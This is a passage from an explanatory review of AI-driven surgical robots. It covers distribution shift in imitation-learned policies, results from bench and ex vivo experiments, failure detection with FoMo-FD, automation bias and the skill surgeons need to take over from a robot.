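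There is less evidence that software can choose between options during an operation. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Resection* describes a program that recognised six tasks with 88% accuracy in videos of surgeons joining the pancreas to the bowel. Advising a surgeon whether to sew differently would require much more than recognising the task. The review adds that researchers in this field have studied video analysis much more than guidance at the moment of a real decision.

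Surgeons' own preferences follow a similar pattern. For *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons, 79% of whom had never used AI assistance while operating. They rated anatomy recognition the most useful of five functions, averaging 4.57. Guidance on decisions scored 3.51, and only the recognition of surgical steps scored lower. These surgeons don't seem to object to software in general, since 75.5% said they would be confident relying on AI tools that had passed clinical validation. This is some evidence that the low score for decision guidance reflects judgement rather than pride.

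The badly inflamed gallbladder is the best example for people who want surgeons to keep the decision. Developers have tested their software least on such cases, surgeons' reasons for choosing an operation distort the records of how similar patients fared, and the patient is asleep and cannot be consulted. A surgeon faces these problems too, but can at least examine the tissue further before choosing.

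Supporters of software reasonably answer that it can prevent harm without making the whole choice. Most of the injuries in Way and colleagues' series began with misread anatomy. A program could reliably alert surgeons when they had not obtained the critical view by assessing only the current situation, without predicting the results of a partial removal or accounting for how the patient felt about a large wound. The alert would help only if the surgeon heeded it, and the surgeon would still have to choose what to do next.

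## Why learned robots fail in situations unlike their training

Even a well-chosen operation can go wrong if the robot can't handle the tissue it encounters. Distribution shift, a difference between conditions in training and in use, is therefore a problem whether a surgeon or software makes the decisions. It is also harder to avoid than in most uses of machine learning, because the robot's own movements can cause it.

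### What a low error on demonstrations means

In imitation learning, each moment of a demonstration is a training example. The policy predicts the next movement, and the computer adjusts the policy slightly to bring the prediction closer to what the demonstrator did. After many thousands of adjustments, the average error is small. Engineers usually measure the error again on recordings they kept out of training.

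Both checks measure how well the policy copies the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator encountered. A skilled person guiding a gripper towards a thread rarely ends up a centimetre to one side of it, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do from there. The policy will still produce a movement if it gets there, but neither check tests whether that movement is any good.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, distinguish the situations the expert meets from those the policy meets when it is in control. Training reduces the policy's average error in the expert's situations, but the patient's safety depends on its errors in the situations it meets itself. The difference matters for a robot because moving to the wrong place changes the next picture it receives. It hardly matters in many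 other uses of machine learning, such as reading X-rays, where misreading one image doesn't change which image comes next.

Learned policies can fail in a situation even when their training demonstrations included similar ones. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes policies trained to pick up a peg from a silicone model of a liver. Of the 180 demonstrations, about 120 had the peg in one region and about 60 had it in a wider area around the liver's uneven surface. A common type of policy called ACT picked up the peg in nine of ten attempts in the first region but only two of ten in the wider area. It tended to reach for the usual spot even when the peg was somewhere else.

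### How small mistakes grow

Suppose a task takes 200 steps, and in familiar situations the policy chooses a wrong movement once in 1,000 steps. It should make a mistake in at most about one attempt in five. However, the first mistake may leave the robot with an unfamiliar view, which makes a second mistake more likely. The second may take the robot even further from the situations it was trained on.

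Ross and colleagues give a limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work:

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of an attempt, T is the number of steps, and ε is the policy's error rate in the situations the expert meets. Each step costs at most 1. The chance that the policy departs from the expert's path at some point is at most T × ε. In the worst case it never returns and every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε. For 200 steps and an error rate of 0.001, that is 0.2 × 200 = 40.

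A robot would reach that limit only if all its mistakes came at the beginning. If the risk of a mistake were the same at every step and the robot never recovered, it would average about 19 wrong steps, because many of the mistakes would come late. A robot that sometimes recovered would do better. But Ross and colleagues point out that on some tasks the number of extra wrong steps does grow with the square of the task's length, so a low error rate on demonstrations can't guarantee anything better in general.

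Because the limit grows with the square of the number of steps, long tasks are much riskier than short ones. Doubling a task from 200 steps to 400 raises the limit from 40 errors to 160. At 1,000 steps the limit is 1,000, so every step could be wrong. A policy that copies surgeons almost perfectly on recordings could therefore still fail in a long operation.

Long sequences are also difficult because each task adds another chance of failure. If a robot has to complete 17 tasks in a row, as SRT-H did on pig gallbladders, and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, it will complete the whole sequence in only 84% of attempts (0.99¹⁷), even if it never encounters an unfamiliar view. To complete the sequence 99% of the time, it would have to succeed at each task about 99.94% of the time.

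In practice the tasks affect one another. In *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a policy on a phantom, an artificial substitute for tissue. In 20 attempts, it reached the needle every time, picked it up 17 times and passed it to the other arm 11 times. The grasp often left the needle slightly tilted, which still counted as a success but made the two arms harder to align. Passing a needle is also harder than reaching for one, so the tilt may explain only part of the drop.

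### Training on the robot's own mistakes

The obvious remedy is to show the policy what to do after it has gone wrong. Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task, and the engineers record the situations it gets into, including the bad ones.
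3. The expert labels each of those situations with the movement they would have made there.
4. The engineers add the new examples to the old ones, train a new policy on all of them, and repeat from step 2.

The limit on the extra cost then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, T. It is u × T × ε, plus a constant that does not depend on T. ε is the error rate in the situations the policy gets into, and u is the most that one wrong movement can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the part that grows with the task is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2, compared with 40 before. The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because an error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve in the messier situations the robot gets into than in the expert's.

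For surgery, the important quantity is u. An expert can open the gripper and try again after a missed grasp, so that mistake does little harm. But an expert who took over after a cut through the common bile duct could not undo the damage. If one wrong movement can spoil all 200 steps, u is 200, and the limit is back at 40. DAgger therefore helps most with correctable mistakes and much less with the ones surgeons fear most.

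It also requires letting the robot make mistakes while someone watches, which engineers can do on a phantom, in a simulator or on tissue removed from the body (ex vivo), but not on a patient. Labelling is also difficult, because a surgeon who could recover with the instruments in hand may struggle to specify the exact movement from a recording. SRT-H's developers avoided some of these problems by deliberately putting the gripper in bad positions and demonstrating the recovery.

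### What changes from one operation to the next

Even a robot that never made a mistake would meet unfamiliar situations, because patients and operating rooms differ. Researchers have tested only a few of the changes in the table on surgical robots, so the answers in the last column are judgements about what is plausible.

| What changes | Why it is difficult for a policy | Could more data cover it? |
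|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | A duct or artery may branch, cross another or lie on the wrong side | Common variants, yes; the rarest ones, probably not |
| Disease | Inflamed tissue is thicker and stiffer, and may stick to its surroundings | Partly; such cases are common, but they differ a lot and surgeons treat them differently |
| Earlier operations | Scar tissue joins organs that are normally separate | Partly; scarring is common, but its pattern varies from patient to patient |
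| Bleeding | Blood covers landmarks and keeps flowing until someone stops it | Its appearance, yes; finding and controlling the source would need recordings of real bleeding |
| Smoke | Cutting with electric current makes smoke that hides the view | Probably; it is routine, and engineers can add it to existing pictures |
| A new camera | Colours, sharpness, angle and delay may all differ | Probably, with some recordings from the new camera |
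| Tissue that deforms | The target moves when the robot touches it | Partly; the recordings must show how tissue responds to the robot's own movements, including its mistakes |

Smoke or a new camera changes the image but not where the robot should cut, so an old demonstration remains correct if engineers alter its colours or add haze. Disease can also change what the robot should do. Reddening the tissue in a demonstration of clipping a healthy duct doesn't teach the robot to treat an inflamed one, because the surgeon might not have clipped an inflamed duct at all.

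Learned robots can fail on tissue that looks familiar if it deforms as they work. Many policies predict a run of movements and carry out several of them before using a new picture. If the tissue stretches in the meantime, the later movements are aimed at where it used to be. Su and colleagues measured this on a soft phantom, where one arm pulled up a small piece and the other cut it off. The robot succeeded in four of ten attempts when it carried out the longest permitted run of movements before looking again, and in six of ten when it carried out 15. When software chose the length by estimating how stable the predictions were, the robot succeeded in seven of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the methods reliably, but the results are consistent with the robot acting on outdated pictures.

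### Tests with a changed background

The clearest test of a change in appearance comes from an assistant's job in open surgery. When a surgeon sews a long wound with one continuous thread, an assistant grasps the thread after each stitch and keeps it tight. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) describes training an inexpensive robotic arm to do this on a silicone skin pad. One person recorded all 160 demonstrations, totaling less than an hour. In every demonstration, a blue surgical drape covered the area around the pad.

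The team trained four types of policy. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from these demonstrations alone. SmolVLA and π0 started from models that other researchers had trained on large collections of pictures, text and robot movements. Each policy then made 20 attempts to find and grasp a thread that a person held still.

The team tested a change of surroundings by removing the drape, which exposed the table, instruments and laboratory clutter. The pad, thread and required movement stayed the same. The team also trained new versions of each policy with only one of the two cameras.

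| Policy | Both cameras, drape in place | Both cameras, drape removed | Camera on the arm only | Side camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| π0 | 75% | 50% | 45% | 15% |

A human assistant would hardly notice that the drape was gone, but without it Diffusion Policy made no coherent attempt at the task in 18 of 20 trials. ACT still reached for the thread but usually misestimated its distance. Wang and colleagues suggest that ACT had learned to estimate depth partly from the background. That shortcut would have worked in every demonstration, so the error on the training recordings could not have revealed it.

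The two policies that started from larger models did better. π0's drop from 15 successes to 10 could be due to chance, but Diffusion Policy's drop from 13 to 2 almost certainly wasn't. Broad earlier training is a likely reason for the difference, though the policies also differed in size and design.

In the camera experiments, the team retrained each policy for the camera it would use, so the lower scores show how much information the missing camera had supplied. Performance could well be worse if a hospital moved a camera after training, but these experiments didn't test that.

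In a final trial, π0 assisted a surgeon who was sewing a phantom. It handled 23 of 25 stitches successfully (92%), compared with 75% in the stricter test. The surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as people do for human assistants, and Wang and colleagues counted a stitch as successful if this didn't interrupt the work. The robot completed all five stitches in three of the five rounds. In the other two, it failed on the fifth stitch, when the gripper went so far off target that the surgeon had to put down an instrument and correct it.

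This is more encouraging for robots that work beside a surgeon, who can correct small errors before they grow, than for robots that work alone. Even under ideal conditions, the best policy missed the thread in a quarter of its attempts.

Moving a policy to another hospital could change the camera, the lighting, the instruments and the team's habits all at once. In the rabbit trial, a different endoscope was enough to reduce the software's accuracy in recognizing the surgical phase to about chance. A hospital could record its own demonstrations and train the policy further. It might not need many, since π0 reached 65% with 64 demonstrations in the suture-following tests, but those demonstrations came from the same bench as the tests.

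### Whether public surgical video can fill the gap

People who expect learned robots to improve quickly can argue that these policies have been trained on very little data. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-H-Embodiment* that for more than a decade the main dataset for surgical manipulation contained about three hours of demonstrations. In language and image recognition, much larger and more varied datasets produced models that work in far more situations, and the same may happen in surgery.

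*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of this reply because it compares more data with more varied data. Ordinary surgical video does not record instrument movements, so the team wrote software to estimate them. The software draws a computer model of the instrument, adjusts its position until the drawing matches the video, and uses the change between frames as an estimate of the movement. The estimated positions were wrong by about 6 millimetres for a needle driver and 9.5 for scissors. Some of this error should cancel out because the policy learns from changes in position, but the movement labels are still rough.

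The first task was to pick up a needle with a research version of the da Vinci. The team recorded demonstrations on a suture pad and added 500 clips, mostly from public collections of surgical video. They tested three types of policy 20 times each in every setting. The table combines the three, so each percentage is out of 60 attempts.

| Training data | Suture pad | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken breast with fake blood |
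|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pad demonstrations | 80% | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 pad demonstrations | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 500 pad demonstrations and 500 video clips | 73% | 42% | 20% |
| The same, with the clips' movements set to zero | 72% | 18% | 15% |

Policies trained only on the pad succeeded four times in five on the pad, but less than one time in five on pig tissue. Doubling the number of pad demonstrations didn't improve success on real tissue, and may have made the policies more dependent on the pad's appearance. Adding the videos more than doubled success on pig tissue, but only when the clips came with estimated movements, apparently because the policies needed some indication of how to move around realistic tissue as well as images of it.

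The second task was to cut a duct or artery between clips that people had already placed. Policies trained only on a phantom succeeded in 12% of attempts on normal pig gallbladders outside the body. Adding 700 video clips to the training raised the success rate to 53%. These videos came from the pig gallbladder collection that Johns Hopkins researchers had made for SRT-H, so the normal test organs resembled the added training data. The improvement shows that data can make a particular kind of tissue familiar, which is useful but different from coping with unfamiliar tissue.

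Chen and colleagues also tested abnormal cases, in which the duct and artery had swapped places or were not fully dissected. Adding the videos raised success from 17% to 40%, which is the best evidence that varied data helps on anatomy outside the training examples. But the robots still failed in most of these attempts, even with clips marking the target. Policies trained only on the phantom sometimes targeted the wrong tube. Those also trained on the videos did so less often, but a surgeon would want to know how often.

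All the tests used the same robot system. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other robots, cameras or operating rooms, or procedures longer than these short tasks.

### Larger datasets and better models

*Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses video without estimating any movements. Its model first learns to predict what a surgical video will show next, then learns from labelled demonstrations to predict the robot's movements together with the resulting images. The idea is that a model that has already learned how tissue and instruments behave will need fewer demonstrations to learn to control a robot.

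The earlier training on video raised average success on four simulated tasks, such as picking up a needle and moving pegs, from 63.5% to 77.8%. The advantage depended partly on when training stopped. In one comparison, success peaked at 86% with video training and 79% without it, but the model with video training fell to 34% when training continued past its peak. Bao and colleagues think it had begun to memorise the limited demonstrations.

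They describe a similar benefit on recordings from a real robot, but give no success rates for it. The simulated tests used the same tasks as the demonstrations and involved no living or ex vivo tissue. These tests support the claim that video can make a set of demonstrations more useful for training, but not that the resulting robot can handle unfamiliar patients.

Open-H-Embodiment attempts to solve the shortage of data. More than 50 institutions contributed 780 hours of video matched to recorded movements, from 20 types of robot. Nelson and colleagues, including Krieger and researchers at the chip maker Nvidia, used the data to train a policy called GR00T-H. It completed a full suturing test in 25% of attempts, while none of the other models they tried completed it. On ex vivo tissue, it averaged 64% success over the 29 steps of a longer suturing sequence.

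These are substantial improvements on a difficult task, but errors still accumulate quickly. If each of 29 steps independently had a 64% chance of success and nobody corrected the robot, it would almost never finish. Success at suturing also doesn't show how well the policy handles unfamiliar tissue.

The SurgVIL experiments provide some evidence on that, because they compared GR00T-H with two other policies, ACT and π0. When all three had task demonstrations only from the suture pad, GR00T-H picked up the needle in eight of 20 attempts on pig tissue, compared with one for ACT and two for π0. On chicken breast with fake blood, it succeeded in four, compared with one each for the others. Its advantage over ACT almost disappeared in the cutting task, where it succeeded in four of 20 attempts on normal pig gallbladders and ACT succeeded in three. GR00T-H's earlier training on surgical data may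 have included similar tissue, so the tissue in the needle tests may not have been entirely new to it.

After the team added video, ACT did better than GR00T-H at cutting normal gallbladders, with 14 successes to 11. For this task, recordings of the right kind of tissue seem to have mattered more than a large surgical model. Broad training on everyday robot tasks has given mixed results. π0 did best at following sutures but worst of the three in most SurgVIL tests.

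Better models can also help when a robot has few demonstrations of a situation. Sheng and colleagues first trained part of their policy to work out three-dimensional shape from the endoscope's two pictures, using 30,000 pairs of computer-generated surgical images and some real ones. In the area with fewer demonstrations, the policy then picked up the peg in eight of ten attempts, compared with two for ACT. On ex vivo gallbladders, it grasped the organ and positioned the other arm for a cut in six of ten attempts, while ACT and Diffusion Policy failed every time. The task required only the motion of cutting, not an actual cut, so the robot didn't have to handle cut tissue.

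The argument that scaling up training will fix these failures is therefore strongest for changes in appearance and position. Several methods have helped robots find a needle, a peg or a clipped duct in scenes that look different from the training examples. But in most of these tests the correct way to handle the object stayed the same, and success rates are still well below what a patient would need.

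More data is less likely to solve the problem of rare events. Open-H-Embodiment contains 172 hours of gallbladder removal. Even if all of it came from real operations lasting about an hour each, it would cover only about 172 operations. At an injury rate of 0.3%, the collection would more likely than not contain no major bile duct injuries. Ten times as much ordinary video might contain about five, each with different anatomy and a different mistake.

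Deliberately collecting examples of injuries and near misses would be far more efficient, but an expert would have to mark each error the surgeon made and also show what the surgeon should have done instead.

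## Who notices in time that a case has become unfamiliar

More recordings will make unfamiliar situations rarer, but some patients will still differ from every training example. Under supervised autonomy, their safety depends on the robot or the surgeon detecting the trouble in time to act. Engineers are building alarms for the robot, and researchers have tested how well doctors check a machine's work.

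### Why a policy's own confidence is a weak signal

A policy produces a movement even in an unfamiliar situation, so engineers need a way to judge how far to trust it. They can estimate its confidence by generating several movements from the same picture, using either one policy or several separately trained copies, and measuring how much the movements differ.

Agreement between copies of a model is not very reassuring, because copies trained on the same demonstrations may share the same flaw. When Wang and colleagues removed the blue drape, ACT still reached for the thread but misjudged the distance, and another copy with the same flaw might have made the same error. Disagreement can also be harmless, since there are often several good ways to grasp a needle.

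Both measures cover only the movement the policy commands, not its result. The needle may slip, or the cables that drive the instrument may leave its tip slightly off the commanded position.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested both measures on failed attempts at four tasks modelled on surgery. Neither measure raised an alarm in any of the 20 attempts where a needle slipped in the gripper, or in any of the ten where the camera froze. But they detected 20 and 17 of the 20 failures where the robot had a poor grip on the needle. Across all the failures, the spread of proposed movements detected 29%, and disagreement between three copies detected 32%.

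### How FoMo-FD works

Huang and colleagues built a detector, FoMo-FD, that checks whether the scene changes as it should after the robot's commands. It relies on a world model, a program that has learned what normally happens next. They trained the model only on successful demonstrations, so nobody had to collect or label failures.

While the robot works, the detector repeats a short cycle:

1. It compresses each camera picture into a small grid of numbers that summarises the scene.
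2. It takes the summaries of four successive pictures, together with the next four movements the robot commands.
3. From these, the world model works out the range of scenes that would normally follow.
4. The detector scores the actual scene after those movements. The less it resembles the normal range, the higher the score.
5. If the score is above a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

On a real robot that updates about ten times a second, four movements take roughly 0.4 seconds.

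The scoring uses a method called flow matching. In training, the world model learns to turn random noise into a plausible next scene, given the earlier pictures and the commands. To score a real scene, the computer runs this process backwards to find the noise that would have produced it. Abnormal scenes usually lead back to points further from the centre of the noise distribution than normal scenes do. The score is the squared distance from that centre, divided by the variance of the noise.

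A simpler method is to predict a single next scene and measure how much the real one differs from it. When Huang and colleagues tried this with the same world model, it detected only 20% of failures with a camera mounted near the instrument. They suggest that the method penalises normal variation, because tissue can move in several acceptable ways after the same pull.

### Setting the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the alarm will keep interrupting good work. If it is too high, failures will go unnoticed. FoMo-FD sets it from a small number of successful rollouts, where a rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a policy. The team records the highest score in each successful rollout, called its peak, and sorts the peaks from smallest to largest. The threshold is the peak at position

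k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here N is the number of rollouts, α is the tolerated false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 19 rollouts and a tolerated rate of 10%, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest peak.

This works because, if another successful rollout is the same kind as the other 19, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It will be above the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%.

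Huang and colleagues tolerated 5%, so their threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. Suppose the two largest peaks were 70 and 95. A failure that scored 80 would set off the alarm at 10% but not at 5%. An engineer who wanted a 1% guarantee would need at least 99 successful rollouts and would probably miss more failures.

The guarantee limits false alarms in successful rollouts like those used for calibration. It doesn't limit how many failures the detector will miss, because no failures went into the calculation. It also stops applying if successful rollouts differ from those used for calibration, so an alarm calibrated on healthy gallbladders might go off repeatedly while a robot works well on an inflamed one.

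### What the detector caught

The team tested FoMo-FD on two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and putting a ring over a post) and two tasks with a research version of the da Vinci (pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a small tube called a shunt). The test set contained 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones, covering 20 types of failure. Ninety of the failures happened without interference. The team caused the other 230, for example by opening the gripper, moving the tissue or adding drops of blood to the image.

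| Method | Camera | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | Wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD | Fixed | 46.2% | 0% |
| FoMo-FD without the robot's commands | Wrist | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Checking whether the current view looks unusual | Wrist | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement between three policies | Both | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Spread of one policy's proposed movements | Both | 29.4% | 0% |
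| General-purpose AI model watching the video | Wrist | 17.8% | 16.2% |

These results are impressive for a detector trained without examples of failure. But the best ones depended on the wrist camera, which sits near the tip of the instrument, and such cameras are still too bulky for keyhole ports. With the fixed camera, FoMo-FD missed more than half of the failures. An endoscope might give a better view than the fixed camera, but the team did not test one.

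With the wrist camera, the detector caught 98.7% of the failures that the team had caused, compared with 87.8% of those that arose naturally. A gripper that suddenly opens is probably easier to detect than a grasp that gradually goes wrong. Over four training runs from different random starting points, the detector averaged 93.4% detection and 4.7% false alarms, so the headline result was slightly better than average.

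Two of the failures are especially relevant to unfamiliar patients. In one, the team held the tissue down, as scar tissue might, so that it would not lift. FoMo-FD detected this in all ten attempts with either camera, and took about a third of a second with the wrist camera. In the other, the needle began in an unfamiliar position. FoMo-FD detected this in all 20 attempts with the wrist camera, but took 3.4 seconds on average. With the fixed camera, it detected the problem in only three.

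Huang and colleagues suggest that FoMo-FD did poorly with the fixed camera because it compares each scene with the moments before it. If the scene was abnormal from the start, the next moment may follow from it normally. A method that checked only whether the current view looked unusual detected 19 of the 20 failures with the same camera. Combining the two methods raised detection with the fixed camera from 46% to 64% across all failures, without increasing false alarms.

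Neither method would necessarily detect the injury that surgeons fear most in a gallbladder removal, a cut to the common bile duct. If the robot mistook that duct for the cystic duct and cut it neatly, the cut would look the same as in a successful operation. FoMo-FD checks for movements that go wrong, so it could miss a well-performed cut to the wrong structure. Way and colleagues attributed nearly all the injuries in their series to misperception, so a separate check on the anatomy would still be necessary.

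The team has also not tested the detector on real tissue or in a living animal. One person recorded all the demonstrations, and the tasks were much shorter than an operation.

### How often the alarm would be right

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts at a task and 20 of them fail. At the wrist camera's rates, the alarm would catch about 19 failures and miss one. It would also sound in 24 or 25 of the 980 successful attempts. More than half of the alarms would be false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 2.5%.

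As the robot improves, a larger share of the alarms are false. If only two attempts in 1,000 failed, the alarm would catch about two failures and still sound falsely about 25 times, so a surgeon would respond to 12 or 13 false alarms for each real problem.

An operation also consists of many tasks. If a robot had to complete 17, as SRT-H did, and each had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 35% of otherwise successful operations would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.975¹⁷). At the 5% chance that Huang and colleagues were willing to tolerate, 58% would.

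One false alarm does little harm if the robot simply stops and the surgeon looks at the screen. After many false alarms, the surgeon could learn to ignore the alarm. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists this alert fatigue among the main risks of software that advises surgeons during an operation.

### Whether surgeons notice when the software is wrong

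If the robot doesn't detect the problem, the surgeon has to. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The SAGES white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* warns that surgeons may passively accept a bad recommendation instead of examining it.

STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarises an experiment that Morais and colleagues published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. Nineteen surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with mock-up overlays suggesting where to cut. Some of the suggestions were wrong. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

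The small gap between those percentages is worrying. If a program is wrong one time in ten and surgeons accept its suggestions at these rates, then out of 1,000 suggestions they would accept about 692 of the 900 correct ones and 61 of the 100 wrong ones. Their review would lower the error rate only from 10% to about 8%, and they would reject 208 correct suggestions.

The 60.6% might include surgeons who would have chosen the same wrong place unaided, so it doesn't measure how often the software changed a surgeon's mind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) used a stricter count, which included only correct judgements that wrong advice had overturned. In its online experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, once by themselves and once with AI advice. The rate of automation bias by this count was 7%. Time pressure did not make this bias more frequent,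 but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The tasks were too different to show which group of doctors was more biased, but the stricter count probably explains part of the gap between 7% and 60.6%.

Still images also leave out much of what a surgeon would use to spot an error. The surgeon can't pull on the tissue, move the camera or remember how the duct looked two minutes earlier. But the images also leave out bleeding, fatigue and pressure to finish, which could make errors harder to spot. A mock program can't show how trust develops over hundreds of operations, or whether real software's errors are easier to notice. The experiment is good evidence that a surgeon's approval doesn't reliably catch errors, but it isn't enough to predict how many wrong cuts surgeons would approve in an operating room.

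Live use can change the software's performance as well as the doctor's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and co-authors in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The program's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, and its advice did not improve their biopsy decisions. Similarly, a surgeon who pulls the gallbladder in the wrong direction could give the software a misleading picture and get misleading advice.

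Video provides a somewhat more realistic test. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* randomly assigned surgeons to watch recordings of real injuries with or without an anatomy overlay from Eureka. On one recording, certified surgeons recognised the injury 84.6% of the time without the overlay and 70.4% with it, while less qualified surgeons did better with it. The difference among certified surgeons could be due to chance. Even without the overlay, about 15% of the certified surgeons missed the injury, although they had been told to record any they saw and were not operating at the same time.

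### When the alarm stays silent

A supervising surgeon may also come to rely on an alarm to signal when something is wrong. No surgical experiment here tests what happens when the alarm stays off, but a mammography study is closely comparable. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the software wrongly raised no concern, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

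AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the software missed a cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at the cancer less often and for less time, so the software had reduced their attention to the suspicious spot rather than persuaded them that it was harmless.

If surgeons reacted in the same way, a mediocre alarm could be worse than none. Suppose 100 failures occur and surgeons respond correctly to every true alarm. Without an alarm, they would miss 29 failures at the mammogram readers' rate. With FoMo-FD and the fixed camera, the alarm would miss about 54 failures, and the surgeons, now less attentive, would miss 61% of those, or about 33. With the wrist camera, the alarm would miss only four or five, of which the surgeons would miss about three. At these rates,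 an alarm would have to detect more than about 52% of failures to reduce the number that surgeons miss.

Evidence from mammograms applies only roughly to surgery, where a surgeon may see blood or bile moments after a mistake. But the calculation does show why engineers should test a detector together with the person who will use it. Both are imperfect, and together they provide much less protection if the detector makes the surgeon less careful.

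### How long taking over takes

With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD raised an alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, counting only the failures it detected. The delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for simulated blood to more than three seconds for the unfamiliar starting position.

After the alarm, the surgeon still has to look at the right place, work out what has happened, regain control of the instruments and choose a response. Huang and colleagues measured the delay by replaying recordings, so nobody had to take over. A trial would need to time the whole interval, up to the surgeon's first useful movement.

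Whether that interval is short enough depends on what the robot is doing. If scissors closed in half a second, an alarm one second after they started closing would be too late to prevent the cut. The same delay would hardly matter while the robot was slowly lifting the gallbladder. The hepatocystic review makes a similar point about software in general, that a warning may be accurate but useless if it appears after a dangerous movement has begun.

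In many failures, the robot could stop by itself and hold the instruments still, giving the surgeon more time. This wouldn't help if an artery was bleeding, and it could do harm if the grippers were stretching fragile tissue. Engineers would have to decide in advance, for each step of the operation, whether the safe response is to stop, let go or maintain pressure.

Understanding the situation can take longer than reaching the controls. Fortune (2025) cites Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, as an example of a failed hand-over. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots had more than four minutes before the crash but did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. A surgeon could take over from a robot within seconds and still misunderstand the anatomy.

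The surgeon's position also affects what they notice. In *How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Change OR Safety Culture?*, Clanahan and Awad (2023) point out that robotic surgery isolates surgeons from many of the sights and sounds of the operating room. A surgeon at the console can reach the controls at once, but may not notice a change in the patient's condition or a worried assistant. A surgeon beside the patient can notice these more easily but needs longer to reach the controls. Someone at the bedside may have to be responsible for speaking up, which is another reason to train the team as well as the surgeon.

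### Whether surgeons would keep the skill to take over

Even a surgeon who notices in time may be out of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported results from four Polish centres after they began routinely using software that highlights adenomas.

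*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Fortune reports that Marcin Romańczyk, a co-author of the study, compared the effect to becoming dependent on Google Maps.

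The study did not assign patients at random, and other things may have changed between the two periods. For example, the patients who had colonoscopies without the software may have been different, or the season may have affected who came in.

A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of such software. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

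| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for patient differences, Pedersen and colleagues found that less experienced doctors improved while using the software, but neither group was significantly better or worse after it was removed. Three doctors in each group found fewer polyps in the last phase than in the first. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, especially since several of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

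The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once people work by themselves again. That would help little under supervised autonomy, because a surgeon would rely on the robot for ordinary cases and have to take over suddenly in a difficult one, which is closer to how the Polish doctors worked than to how the Norwegian doctors did.

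The colonoscopy results may also understate the problem. Both groups of doctors still handled the instrument and examined the bowel, and the software only pointed things out. A surgeon who watched a robot dissect would also get less practice in the movements. Their manual skill would probably decline, but the fall in adenoma detection doesn't show how quickly.

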